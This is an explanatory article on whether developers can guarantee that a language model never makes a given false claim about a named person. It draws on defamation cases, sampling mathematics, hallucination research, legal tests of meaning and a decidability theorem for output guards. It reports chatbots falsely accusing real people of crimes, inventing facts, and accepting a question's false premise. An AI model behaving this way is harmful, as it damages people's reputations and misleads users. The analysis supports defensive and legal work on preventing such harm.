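# Can developers guarantee that a language model never asserts a given claim about a named person?

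## How language models come to make false statements about people

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on very large collections of text and offer them to the public through chatbots and search engines. The answers are fluent, but some are false. A false answer that accuses a real person of a crime may be defamation, the legal wrong of communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Since 2023, several people and firms have sued or threatened to sue AI companies over such answers.

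A Taiwanese round-up, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), describes five disputes over false statements about people by language models. In one, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed ChatGPT's summary of the lawsuit. In another, ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal in which he was actually the whistleblower. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the statement, but he ultimately did not sue.

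Hood wanted the false statement to stop, and a fictional case shows how demanding that request is. Users of a chatbot have begun to receive answers falsely stating that Orla Venn, an accountant, was convicted of embezzlement. She once testified as a witness at someone else's embezzlement trial, so truthful documents mention her name close to the crime. Another person also shares her name. Her lawyer writes to the developer to demand that the chatbot never make the statement again. The target claim is the specific statement that the system must not assert, here that Orla Venn the accountant was convicted of embezzlement. What can the developer truthfully promise her?

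### Tokens, probabilities and chance

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to score every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 draws.

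Most developers tune the draw with a number known as the temperature, T. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the chance of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the lead of the favourite, and at temperature zero, by convention, the routine simply takes the top-scoring token. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three tokens can follow "In 2019 the accountant Orla Venn was", and that at T = 1 their chances are 60% for "appointed", 30% for "called" and 10% for "convicted". At T = 0.6 the chances become about 73%, 23% and 4%. A hundred users who ask the same question at that setting will get around four answers that begin with a conviction.

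Each token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has begun a sentence about a conviction, it can easily complete the false claim. "Embezzlement" is a likely ending for a sentence about an accountant whose name appears in reports of an embezzlement trial. Some products never sample the least likely tokens, but this offers Venn little protection, because the target claim consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order and may contain no improbable token.

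At temperature zero, the model no longer picks words at random, but answers still vary because small changes in wording or earlier conversation alter the scores. Inforrm, a media-law blog, notes in its analysis of the Walters case that outputs can differ considerably between users even when their prompts are similar. In practice, temperature is often above zero. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, lists defaults in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

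In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

### The model and the product around it

The public uses a product that combines the model, which is the trained network, with filters, instructions and search tools. A developer can intervene at five points, which are easiest to see by following the question "Who is Orla Venn?" through the system.

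Long before a user asks a question, the developer fits the model to a huge body of text in pretraining, then adjusts it in post-training, often with human ratings of sample answers. The developer can remove documents about Venn before training, or later try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. When the question arrives, the product adds the developer's standing instructions ahead of it, and these could include a sentence about Venn. The product may then run a search and give the model the documents it finds, so that the answer doesn't depend on memory alone. As the model generates its reply, the sampling routine can rule out particular tokens. Finally, a guard, meaning any program that inspects an output and passes or blocks it before the user sees it, can check the finished text. OpenAI has intervened late in this process.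 For a time, ChatGPT broke off whenever a reply reached certain people's names, including Hood's.

Of these interventions, only the first, training, is part of the model itself. When a company publishes its model for anyone to download, whoever runs a copy decides on the instructions, the search tool, the sampling and the guard. A developer may therefore be able to make a promise about its own chatbot that it cannot make about its model.

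### Where the false statements come from

The best-studied cause is that models invent facts about people when the training text contains little about them. Kalai and colleagues explain this by showing that a model that always produced valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model must make errors where the two are hard to tell apart. Birthdays are hard in this way because, unlike spelling, they follow no pattern a model could learn, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. From this they derive a bound known from earlier work, that after pretraining, the rate of invention on such patternless facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, false answers can be expected on at least a fifth of birthdays. The bound holds even if the training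 text contains no errors. But it covers wrong answers of every kind together, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model will invent a conviction as opposed to a wrong employer.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and models trained on their ratings learn this preference.

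Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts that the model declined questions about unfamiliar people by default, and that internal signals marking a name as known switched this default off. The model declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but started to invent answers when the researchers artificially injected signals of familiarity. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this goes wrong in ordinary use when the model recognises a name but holds little specific information about the person. The study, published in March 2025, describes one model, and newer ones may work differently. If the finding carries over,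 a model might decline questions about a complete unknown and answer correctly about a celebrity, but it would recognise Venn's name from a handful of trial reports and have so little information about her that its answers would be guesses.

Confusion between people is a separate cause. A model learns associations between names and other words rather than keeping a separate record for each person, so text about two people called Orla Venn contributes to the same associations unless the surrounding words, such as a town or a profession, distinguish them. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023, alleging that its Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. A model can also get a person's role wrong. ChatGPT correctly linked Hood to the bribery scandal but put him on the wrong side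 of it, and a model could just as easily describe Venn as a convict when she was a witness.

Sometimes the model repeats a falsehood that a person wrote. Kalai and colleagues assume that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. A search tool can also supply false text. If a blog post wrongly reports that Venn went to prison, and the product fetches that post, a model that summarises it faithfully will produce the target claim. The model has not malfunctioned in this case, and retraining it would not help while the post stays online. A model with a search tool can also add a falsehood that its sources do not contain. In the case behind one of the German orders against AI companies, Google's AI summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams, and Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that this connection appeared in none of the sources the summaries cited.

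The last cause is the user's own question. "Why did Orla Venn go to prison?" assumes that she was convicted, and in most text that people write, an answer accepts the premise of the question. Training on human ratings strengthens this tendency, because raters prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of explanations for invented answers. A user who has heard a rumour about Venn and only wants to check it may well phrase the question this way.

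An outsider often cannot tell which cause produced a false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost customers who had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had been no lawsuit, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The company's account shows that Google's summary was false, but not whether the system invented the settlement, took it from another firm's history or misread a page. Venn faces the same uncertainty. Any of these causes can produce the same sentence about her, so a remedy aimed at one leaves her exposed to the others.

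### How often current models guess

The most widely reported measure of guessing is a test called AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. The model has no search tool. Its instructions tell it to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. One sample question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the "hallucination rate" is

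incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which is roughly how often it guesses when it does not know the answer.

On the current version of the test, which has 3,000 questions, rates vary widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

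These figures are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, or fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. For Opus 5.5, the published scores imply about 17 per hundred. The rate among questions a model can't answer correctly is more informative for a private person like Venn, because those include nearly all the questions one could ask about her. Even that rate is a poor guide to how often a model would make false accusations against her. The test questions ask for expert facts and seldom concern private individuals, a product with a search tool may do better, and most wrong guesses about an accountant would not accuse her of anything.

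The rate also changes with each release. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A promise to Venn based on one model's measured behavior would need new evidence when the next model replaces it.

A developer can reduce guessing by making the model decline more often, but this can leave many questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on questions about particular people and things, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the facts in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined more often and made up answers in 30% of cases, compared with almost 59% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious, each declining about half of all the questions. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Such a model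 would never defame Orla Venn, but it would also fail to give true information about her, such as that she is an accountant.

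## What counts as asserting a claim about a named person

A developer that wants its chatbot to keep answering questions about Orla Venn must decide which answers it promises never to give. These answers form the forbidden set, which contains every output that counts as asserting the target claim, whatever its wording. An output belongs to the set if it asserts that Venn the accountant was convicted of embezzlement. People can disagree about whether an output asserts anything, whether it asserts that conviction, and whether it refers to that Venn.

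Whether an output asserts a claim also depends on the conversation around it. If a user asks "Was Orla Venn convicted of embezzlement?" and the product replies "Yes", it asserts the target claim, but the same reply to "Is Orla Venn an accountant?" is harmless and true. Similarly, in the case of the two Munich publishers, Google's summary opened with "Ja" after someone searched for a company's name together with the German word for a scam. The regional court, LG München I (2026), cited this opening as one reason for treating the summary as Google's own statement rather than just a list of search results.

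### Assertion and mention

A model can include a sentence in an answer without presenting it as true. It can ask whether "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement" is true, suppose it for the sake of argument, give it to a character in a novel, or quote it from a blog post to correct it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, which asserts nothing even though the words keep their meaning. Williams and Bayne add that researchers who worry about invented answers already rely on this distinction, since they object more to falsehoods presented as facts than to falsehoods in a story the user requested.

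Answers that repeat what the user or a third party said are harder to classify. Suppose a user writes that Venn went to prison for embezzlement and asks for help with a letter to her. "You mentioned that Venn went to prison" only reports the user's message. "Since Venn has served her sentence, you could begin by wishing her well" presupposes the claim, so it belongs in the forbidden set even though the user brought the claim up. The question "When did Venn leave prison?" belongs there for the same reason, but "Was Venn convicted?" does not.

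Attribution is another difficult case. "According to a blog post, Venn was convicted" is literally true if the post says so. But most readers would believe Venn was convicted, because the answer gives them no reason to doubt the post. Similarly, English defamation law generally treats a person who repeats an allegation like one who makes it.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Many philosophers deny that a chatbot can make assertions. If they are right, and the promise uses "assert" in their sense, no output would break it. A developer could then truthfully promise Venn that its chatbot will never assert that she was convicted, even if users kept reading in its output that she was.

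In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for asserting. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. They allow that a model trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but hold that it fails the second. As Williams and Bayne explain their argument, a sanction works only if listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It seems odd to say that this thermometer asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it. In their view, a chatbot is in the same position, because its training responds to human ratings but there is little reason to think it has interests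 that a bad reputation could harm.

Other objections concern whether a chatbot has the mental states that assertion requires. Ants that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would assert nothing, because they don't intend to say anything, and on some accounts a speaker must also be capable of believing what it says. Williams and Bayne reply that people use chatbots because the answers are often informative, and that chatbots can defend a statement, explain it and withdraw it when a user shows it to be wrong. They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, in partial form. They call her answer a "proto-assertion" and think that what current chatbots say belongs in the same category.

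It would suit Venn better if the company made the assertion through its chatbot, as a father makes a request through his eight-year-old daughter when he sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne doubt that companies make assertions this way through general-purpose chatbots, because nobody at the company composed or endorsed the particular sentence. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to accuse Mark Walters of anything.

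Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's words have their ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions. When it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence means what it usually does and is true. People who call an answer a hallucination already assume that the words have meaning, since meaningless text could not be false. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts instead from the claim that widely accepted theories imply that chatbot text is meaningless, and argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat it as speech. But even if Mallory is right, a client who reads that Venn is a convicted embezzler may still take her business elsewhere, so for a promise to Venn it is enough to ask how people read the words.

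### The reasonable reader

Courts ask much the same question, so they don't need a theory of chatbot assertion. Google argued before the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) that the disputed summaries were not its "assertions". The court instead asked what an unprejudiced and reasonable public would understand the text to mean, given its wording and context. Neither the speaker's intention nor the affected person's interpretation is decisive.

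English courts likewise consider the impression a statement would make on an ordinary reasonable reader, as Lord Justice Warby explained in the Court of Appeal's *John Alexander Melvin Hemming v Sonia Vanessa Poulton & Ors* (2025). This reader does not study each word. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court considered a Facebook post in which a woman wrote that her former husband had tried to strangle her. The trial judge had consulted a dictionary and concluded that she was accusing him of trying to kill her. The Supreme Court held that an ordinary reader would have understood only that he had grasped her by the throat and applied force.

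The test still leaves room for argument about how much the reader knows. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if it could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The Walters court applied this test to a reader in the journalist's position. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received repeated warnings about errors, and was using a version whose information ended before the lawsuit began. The court found that such a reader would not have taken the embezzlement story as fact without checking it.

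Walters had already objected to this reasoning in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), where he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by admitting that the story may not be true. Google argued similarly in Munich that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check them by following the links. The Munich judges rejected this argument because the summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The two decisions are compatible on their facts, since the Walters case concerned a sceptical journalist and the Munich case concerned the general public. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects it to become harder to assume that readers are wary as people trust AI more.

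A promise to Venn has to assume a reader who is less wary than the journalist, someone who knows little about Venn and asks because they want to find out. If a standing warning that "answers may contain mistakes" removed an output from the forbidden set, it would remove every output, and the developer could keep its promise without changing anything. Whether Venn could win damages for a given answer is a separate question, which may also depend on fault and harm.

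### From identical words to insinuation

The target claim can appear in many forms besides "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement". "A jury found Venn guilty of stealing her employer's money" says nearly the same thing. Theft and embezzlement are different offences in some legal systems, but Venn's clients would hardly care about the difference. Translation can also change the meaning slightly, since the usual German word for embezzlement, *Unterschlagung*, also covers keeping lost property one has found. Requiring an exact match of meaning is therefore too strict, even for plain restatements.

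Some sentences imply the conviction without stating it. "Venn did not appeal against her embezzlement conviction" denies only the appeal, and nobody could ordinarily accept the sentence without also accepting the conviction. "Venn served two years for embezzlement" implies the conviction because it is common knowledge that courts convict people before sentencing them. An entailment check tests whether one text, read normally, implies another. The definition needs "read normally" because the conviction does not follow from the second example by strict logic without that common knowledge.

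Other damaging statements do not assert the target claim. "Venn was accused of embezzlement" does not imply that a court convicted her. ChatGPT's false statement about Walters also described an accusation rather than a conviction, so a promise modelled on Venn's would not have covered it. Venn's promise also would not cover "Venn is not someone to trust with money", which is an opinion. German courts treat a statement as factual if evidence could prove it, and the target claim meets that test because court records can show whether Venn has a conviction. Her lawyer could ask for a broader target claim, such as any involvement in embezzlement other than as a witness, but the developer would then have to judge many more borderline answers.

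Insinuation is the most difficult form. Suppose that Venn left her firm a month after the trial for unrelated reasons. The sentence "Venn appeared in court over the embezzlement and left her firm soon afterwards" is then true, but many readers will suspect her of embezzlement. The Munich court held that a claim "between the lines" can be unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers are compelled to draw from the text. The judges reasoned that speakers would otherwise have to foresee and reject every possible inference. Under this test, the sentence about Venn is probably outside the forbidden set, because a reader could just as well conclude that she had testified.

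A speaker can also insinuate something while denying that they are saying it. In the Hemming case, a journalist discussed an allegation that someone else had made, and said in the same interview that she was not making any accusations about the claimant, a former MP. He argued that viewers would still understand her to be accusing him of a serious crime, which she disputed. The same question arises if a chatbot writes "I'm not saying Venn is guilty, but..." The disclaimer is evidence of how a reader would understand the answer, but it isn't decisive if everything after it points to Venn's guilt.

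### Which Orla Venn

Suppose the other Orla Venn is a florist who was convicted of embezzlement. "Orla Venn, the florist, was convicted of embezzlement" is then true and should remain available to users. Without the words "the florist", the sentence is still true of one woman, but the accountant's clients will read it as being about the accountant. Here too, the conversation can help show which woman is meant, since a user who asked about an accountant will take the answer to be about her.

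Like Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft, a more recent case concerns a mix-up of this kind. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google after AI Overview* reports that the musician Ashley MacIsaac is seeking $1.5 million from Google, alleging that its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Another man with the same surname had committed such offences. According to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, Google's summaries about MacIsaac later mentioned the errors that had been removed, and a search about the other man's offences returned a warning that the two men had been mistakenly linked. A promise never to mention the false claim would have ruled out these corrections too.

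An answer can also identify Venn without naming her. The leading English authority concerns a Channel 4 broadcast about abuse at a Malaysian factory that made Dyson products. Two Dyson companies sued, although the broadcast did not give their full corporate names. Shipman (2023), in *Dyson v Channel 4, Court of Appeal grants claimants' appeal on reference*, explains that the first judge looked for a precise name for each company. The Court of Appeal instead asked what a hypothetical viewer acquainted with the companies would understand, and such a viewer would recognise them from what the broadcast said about an iconic British company. This viewer is not assumed to know everything, and claimants must specify which facts about themselves the viewer would know.

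In *Mr Andrew Bridgen v Mr Matt Hancock*, a libel claim over a tweet that named nobody, the judge distinguished two ways a statement can identify someone. In "ordinary reference", the words themselves would lead people who know the claimant to realise who is meant. A "reference innuendo" depends on particular facts that only some readers know. If Venn was the only accountant to appear at the trial, "the accountant in the trial" identifies her to anyone who followed it, while "the woman who moved out of number 12 last spring" identifies her only to her neighbours.

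Misspellings and nicknames are much simpler. An acquaintance of Venn's would recognise "Orla Ven" or "O. Venn the accountant" at once, but a program that searched for her exact name would miss both.

### Ten outputs about Orla Venn

The table applies these distinctions to ten outputs. Unless it says otherwise, the user has asked a general question about Venn the accountant.

| | Output | Does it count? | Why people may disagree |
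|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | The sentence is true of the florist. |
| 2 | "A jury found the accountant Orla Venn guilty of stealing her employer's money." | Yes | Theft and embezzlement can be separate offences. |
| 3 | "Yes", after the user asks whether Venn was convicted of embezzlement | Yes | The word by itself has nothing to do with Venn. |
| 4 | "Venn did not appeal against her embezzlement conviction." | Yes | Taken literally, the sentence only denies an appeal. |
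| 5 | "According to a blog post, Venn was convicted of embezzlement." | Yes | The sentence is true if the post exists. |
| 6 | "A blog post reported that Venn was convicted, but she was only a witness." | No | It tells some users about a rumour they had never heard. |
| 7 | "Venn denies she was convicted." | No | Readers may wonder why she needs to deny it. |
| 8 | "The accountant in the trial went to prison." | Only if the reader can tell that it means Venn | The defendant may have been an accountant too. |
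| 9 | A story in which a character called Orla Venn goes to prison for embezzlement | Usually not | Readers may take the character for the real Venn. |
| 10 | "Venn appeared in court over the embezzlement and left her firm soon afterwards." | Probably not | Both facts are true, but together they suggest guilt. |

Output 7 doesn't assert the conviction, though Venn might reasonably want to add it to the forbidden set. Convictions are on public record, so a reader may expect the chatbot to know whether there was one and find it suspicious that the answer gives only her word. But a rule against the sentence would make it difficult to report her side of the story. Output 6 is the better answer because it states what happened.

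Whether output 8 counts as asserting the claim depends on who is reading and what they asked. If the defendant was also an accountant and did go to prison, the sentence is true. But a user who asked "What happened to Orla Venn after the trial?" would take it to be about Venn, and then it would count.

The story in output 9 is harmless if the user asked for crime fiction and the model happened to choose the name. It is harder to defend if the character is an accountant who appears at a recognisable version of the real trial, because Venn's acquaintances may read it as thinly disguised fact. A user could also copy a paragraph from the story and post it elsewhere as news. The output was fiction when the product wrote it, so it seems fairer to say the user made the false assertion.

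### Four versions of the forbidden set

People will disagree about borderline cases, so a promise to Venn should specify what the forbidden set includes. Four versions of the set are useful, and each contains everything in the one before it.

The narrowest version, fixed wordings, covers every output that includes a sentence from an agreed list, such as "Orla Venn was convicted of embezzlement." Context makes no difference, so a story or a correction that includes a listed sentence counts, and so does a true statement about the florist in the same words. The rule is crude, but anyone can apply it by comparing characters, and a correction can easily avoid the listed wording. If the list contains only the example sentence, the rule covers only output 1.

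Paraphrases adds every output that states the conviction directly, in any words or language. These include the jury's verdict in output 2 and the "Yes" in output 3, which counts because the user's question supplies the rest of the statement.

The third version, implications, adds outputs that would lead a reasonable reader, given the conversation and common knowledge, to conclude that Venn was convicted. These include output 4, which omits the appeal, and output 5, which leaves the blog post unchallenged. They also include output 8 if the conversation has made clear that the accountant is Venn.

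The widest version adds every output that some reader could accept and combine with whatever else they know or believe to conclude that Venn was convicted. Outputs 7, 9 and 10 now count, and so does output 8 in any conversation. Only the correction in output 6 is still excluded, because a reader who accepts it cannot also believe that she was convicted. But this version also includes "Orla Venn is an accountant", because a reader may have heard elsewhere that the accountant in the trial went to prison. Almost any true statement about her could lead some reader to the same conclusion.

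Courts avoid this result by limiting what the reader is assumed to know and how far the reader may speculate. The acquaintance in the Dyson case knows the claimant's main attributes but not everything about the claimant, and the Munich judges required a compelling conclusion. The courts' approach comes closest to implications, but the reader also knows what Venn's acquaintances know about who she is. "The accountant in the trial went to prison" can therefore count as a claim about her even if the conversation never names her.

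## What a guarantee can mean, and when an exact filter exists

Even if Orla Venn's lawyer and the developer agree on a forbidden set, they may mean different things by "never". A model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, so a guarantee about its answers is about probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the answer to prompt x belongs to the forbidden set, where x includes the whole conversation so far.

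### Three promises

The strongest promise the developer could make is that the claim has no chance of appearing, whatever anyone types:

P(x) = 0 for every prompt x

A weaker promise tolerates a small chance but caps it for every prompt at a stated number ε, such as one in a million:

P(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

Each of these is a worst-case guarantee, a promise that holds for every possible prompt, including those written to defeat it. The weakest promise is an average-case guarantee, which limits only the error rate over a stated pattern of use. If D(x) is the share of use that consists of prompt x, the developer promises that

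Σₓ D(x) · P(x) ≤ ε

A cap of ε limits the chance of a forbidden answer on each attempt, so the overall risk grows with the number of attempts. Over N independent attempts, the chance of at least one forbidden answer can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is one in a million, this upper limit is about 0.1% for a thousand questions about Venn and 63% for a million.

A low average error rate can hide frequent false claims about one person. Suppose the product answers a billion prompts a week, and 500 of them concern Venn. Even if all 500 answers called her a convicted embezzler, the overall error rate would be only one in two million. A promise useful to her would have to count only the questions about her, and even that rate could hide frequent false answers to a particular question. If the promised error rate is 1%, and "Why did Orla Venn go to prison?" makes up 2% of the questions about her,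 the product could answer that question falsely half the time and still keep the promise.

The promises also differ in what they cover. Only a hard rule can reliably reduce a probability to exactly zero, and such a rule is normally part of the product rather than the model, so the zero promise does not cover downloaded copies of the model. But a guard that blocks every member of the forbidden set works whichever model produced the text, so the developer could extend the promise to all later versions if it kept the guard in place.

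A cap can cover either the model or the product, but it depends on the probabilities that one trained network assigns, so the developer would have to repeat the proof for the next model. An average rate describes one version of the product under one pattern of use. It can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, for example when a newspaper article about the trial leads thousands of people to ask about Venn.

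### Why "never" needs a hard rule

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never produces zero, because exp(z) is positive for every finite score z. Every token therefore has some chance of appearing at every step, and so does every sequence of tokens up to the length limit. If the model gave each of the ten tokens in a false sentence a probability of one in a thousand, the whole sentence would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Training can lower that probability further, but not to zero, because it doesn't change the formula. Computers do round extremely small numbers to zero, but developers can't base a guarantee on this side effect of computer arithmetic.

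Every token has some chance of being chosen at any temperature above zero, however low. At temperature zero, each prompt has only one possible answer, so P(x) is either 0 or 1. To guarantee that P(x) is always 0, the developer would have to know that no prompt leads to a forbidden answer, and there are far too many prompts to try.

Many products also discard unlikely tokens before each draw. One common method, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most likely tokens. Another, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose chances add up to at least p. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes always choosing the top token as the extreme case of this approach. In the earlier example, "convicted" had a 10% chance and two more likely words shared the other 90%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would remove "convicted", but p = 0.95 would keep it.

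These cuts do make some text impossible. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked which of the tokens in human-written texts five open models could have produced. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step would have excluded about 18% of the tokens the writers chose, and keeping fifty would have excluded about 8%. But the cut depends on how a token ranks at one point in one text, not on what the finished sentence means. After a question that assumes Venn went to prison, "convicted" may be among the most likely tokens, in which case the cut will keep it.

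Guaranteeing "never" therefore requires a rule that applies whatever the scores are. The developer can rule out tokens during the draw (constrained generation) or place a guard after the model. If the guard blocks an answer, the user cannot see it, however likely the model was to write it.

Training alone is a poor substitute for such a rule. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts will raise that chance. A model that almost never accuses Venn in ordinary use may still do so readily when given some unusual prompts.

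### Silence is always sound

The Santa Clara University technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes two properties people want in a guard. A sound guard blocks every output in the forbidden set, and a permissive guard passes every output outside it. An exact guard does both.

A guard can easily be sound by blocking every output, or permissive by passing every output. The developer can therefore always keep the zero promise by switching the chatbot off. The practical question is how many false blocks, meaning permitted outputs that the guard withholds, the developer must accept for the guard to be sound.

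Even a refusal can imply the forbidden claim. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a censorship mechanism as one that replaces forbidden text with other text, which must itself be permitted. "I can't discuss Orla Venn's embezzlement conviction" would fail this test because it presupposes the conviction, while "I can't help with that" would pass.

A less drastic sound guard passes only answers from an approved list. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of outputs, a long enough finite list can make false blocks as rare as desired. For a general chatbot, the list would be impossibly long, since few answers repeat word for word. An approved list is more realistic for questions about one person. The product could answer any question about Venn with a prewritten statement that she is an accountant who testified as a witness at an embezzlement trial.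 But it would first have to recognise every conversation about her, including those that refer to her only as "the woman who moved out of number 12 last spring".

### When an exact guard exists

With an exact guard, the developer would not face this trade-off. Amer and colleagues prove that the existence of such a guard depends on whether the forbidden set is decidable. A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm, given any string, always finishes and correctly determines whether the string is in the set.

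The theorem applies to a model that can emit any finite string, given a suitable prompt and random draws. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable.

One half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides the set, the developer can use it as the guard by running it on each output and blocking any that are in the set.

For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard. Anyone could then use it to decide whether an arbitrary string w is forbidden:

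1. Go through all combinations of a prompt and a random seed, which fixes the model's random draws, in some set order. Run the model on each combination until it outputs w. Because the model can emit every string, this search eventually succeeds.
2. Give the guard w together with the prompt that produced it.
3. See whether the guard blocks w. An exact guard blocks w if it is forbidden and passes it if it is not, so the verdict answers the question.

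These steps work for every string, so they form an algorithm that decides the set. If no such algorithm can exist, neither can an exact guard. The search in step 1 is necessary because an exact guard only has to be right about outputs the model can give to a particular prompt.

When the set is undecidable, every guard must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, an algorithm could check each string against a list of those exceptions before using the guard, and it would always be right, which is impossible. If the guard is sound, all of its mistakes are false blocks.

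In this model, an output is either forbidden or permitted regardless of the prompt, but whether "Yes" asserts that Venn was convicted depends on the question it answers. The argument can account for this if the forbidden set consists of pairs of a conversation and a reply. If every reply is possible in every conversation, an exact guard must classify every pair correctly, so the guard is itself an algorithm for deciding whether a pair is forbidden.

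#### Sets that pass and sets that fail

An exact guard exists for fixed wordings, the narrowest version of Venn's forbidden set, because a simple program can check an output for listed phrases in a single pass from left to right, taking one step per character. Rules of this kind can also take some context into account, for example by blocking "Orla Venn" unless "the florist" comes next.

Some sets defined by truth have no exact filter. For example, no algorithm can pick out exactly the false statements of ordinary arithmetic, a consequence of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Whether a filter exists depends on how much the statements can express. If they involve addition but not multiplication, an algorithm can decide which are true.

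A set defined by what a program does may also have no exact filter. Suppose the policy forbids any program that would perform a certain harmful action. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then performs the action if M finishes. The new program is forbidden exactly when M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can identify all the forbidden programs.

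Amer and colleagues extend this argument to messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that their theorem does not cover persuading real people.

### Does the theorem apply to Orla Venn?

The theorem rules out an exact guard for Venn only if the model can emit every string and the forbidden set is undecidable. Both premises are doubtful in her case.

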